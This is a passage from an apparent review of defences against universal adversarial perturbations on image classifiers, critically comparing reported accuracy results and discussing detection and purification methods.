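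A second test used a gradient attack on ResNet-152, again after extra training on attacks against the defence. The defended network was 73.1% accurate under a new attack, compared with 27.0% for the undefended network and 63.5% for one with standard adversarial training. Borkar and colleagues also list 72.7% for shared adversarial training, which they took from Mummadi and colleagues' paper. That number matches the *clean* accuracy of one of that paper's hardened networks, which distinguished only 200 ImageNet classes, so it cannot be reliably compared with the 73.1%.

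Borkar and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the type of defence but cannot access the defended model. They computed perturbations on defended versions of CaffeNet and ResNet-152 and applied them to defended versions of three other networks, which kept between 88.9% and 96.3% of their accuracy on mixed test sets. This suggests that attacks on one defended network do not transfer well to another. However, the paper does not report how well these perturbations worked on the networks they were computed on, and weak perturbations would transfer poorly anyway.

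Each of these adaptive attacks optimised one pattern directly. Neither Akhtar and colleagues nor Borkar and colleagues report training a new generator against the classifier and corrector together. Borkar and colleagues' 84.0% for NAG therefore measures resistance to a generator trained against the undefended CaffeNet. It does not show whether the defended network has its own large family of universal perturbations, as the retrained networks did in Hayes and Danezis's repeated game.

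### Detection without samples of the family

A detector can avoid overfitting to known perturbations by learning what natural images look like instead. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with CLIP. It adds small trainable networks to CLIP's image and text encoders and also learns the text prompts, so that natural images occupy a compact region of the model's internal representation. The detector flags images that do not fit that region as anomalies.

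Zhang and colleagues seem to use "universal" in their title to describe the range of attacks that the detector should cover, not perturbations that work on many images. The detector needs no model of the perturbation family, so it doesn't depend on how varied a generator's samples are. It does need a good model of natural images, since an unusual but genuine photograph could also look like an anomaly. They describe the detector as independent of the type of attack. That claim needs testing against both unfamiliar perturbations and perturbations made with knowledge of the detector.

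Correction can also work without perturbation samples, as in diffusion-based purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean a possibly perturbed image. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* reports that its single protective pattern remained highly effective after such purification, performing as well as or better than the image-specific patterns it was compared with. This shows that a general model of natural images will not always remove a universal pattern, but it doesn't measure how well purification would protect a classifier, because the pattern targets image editing.
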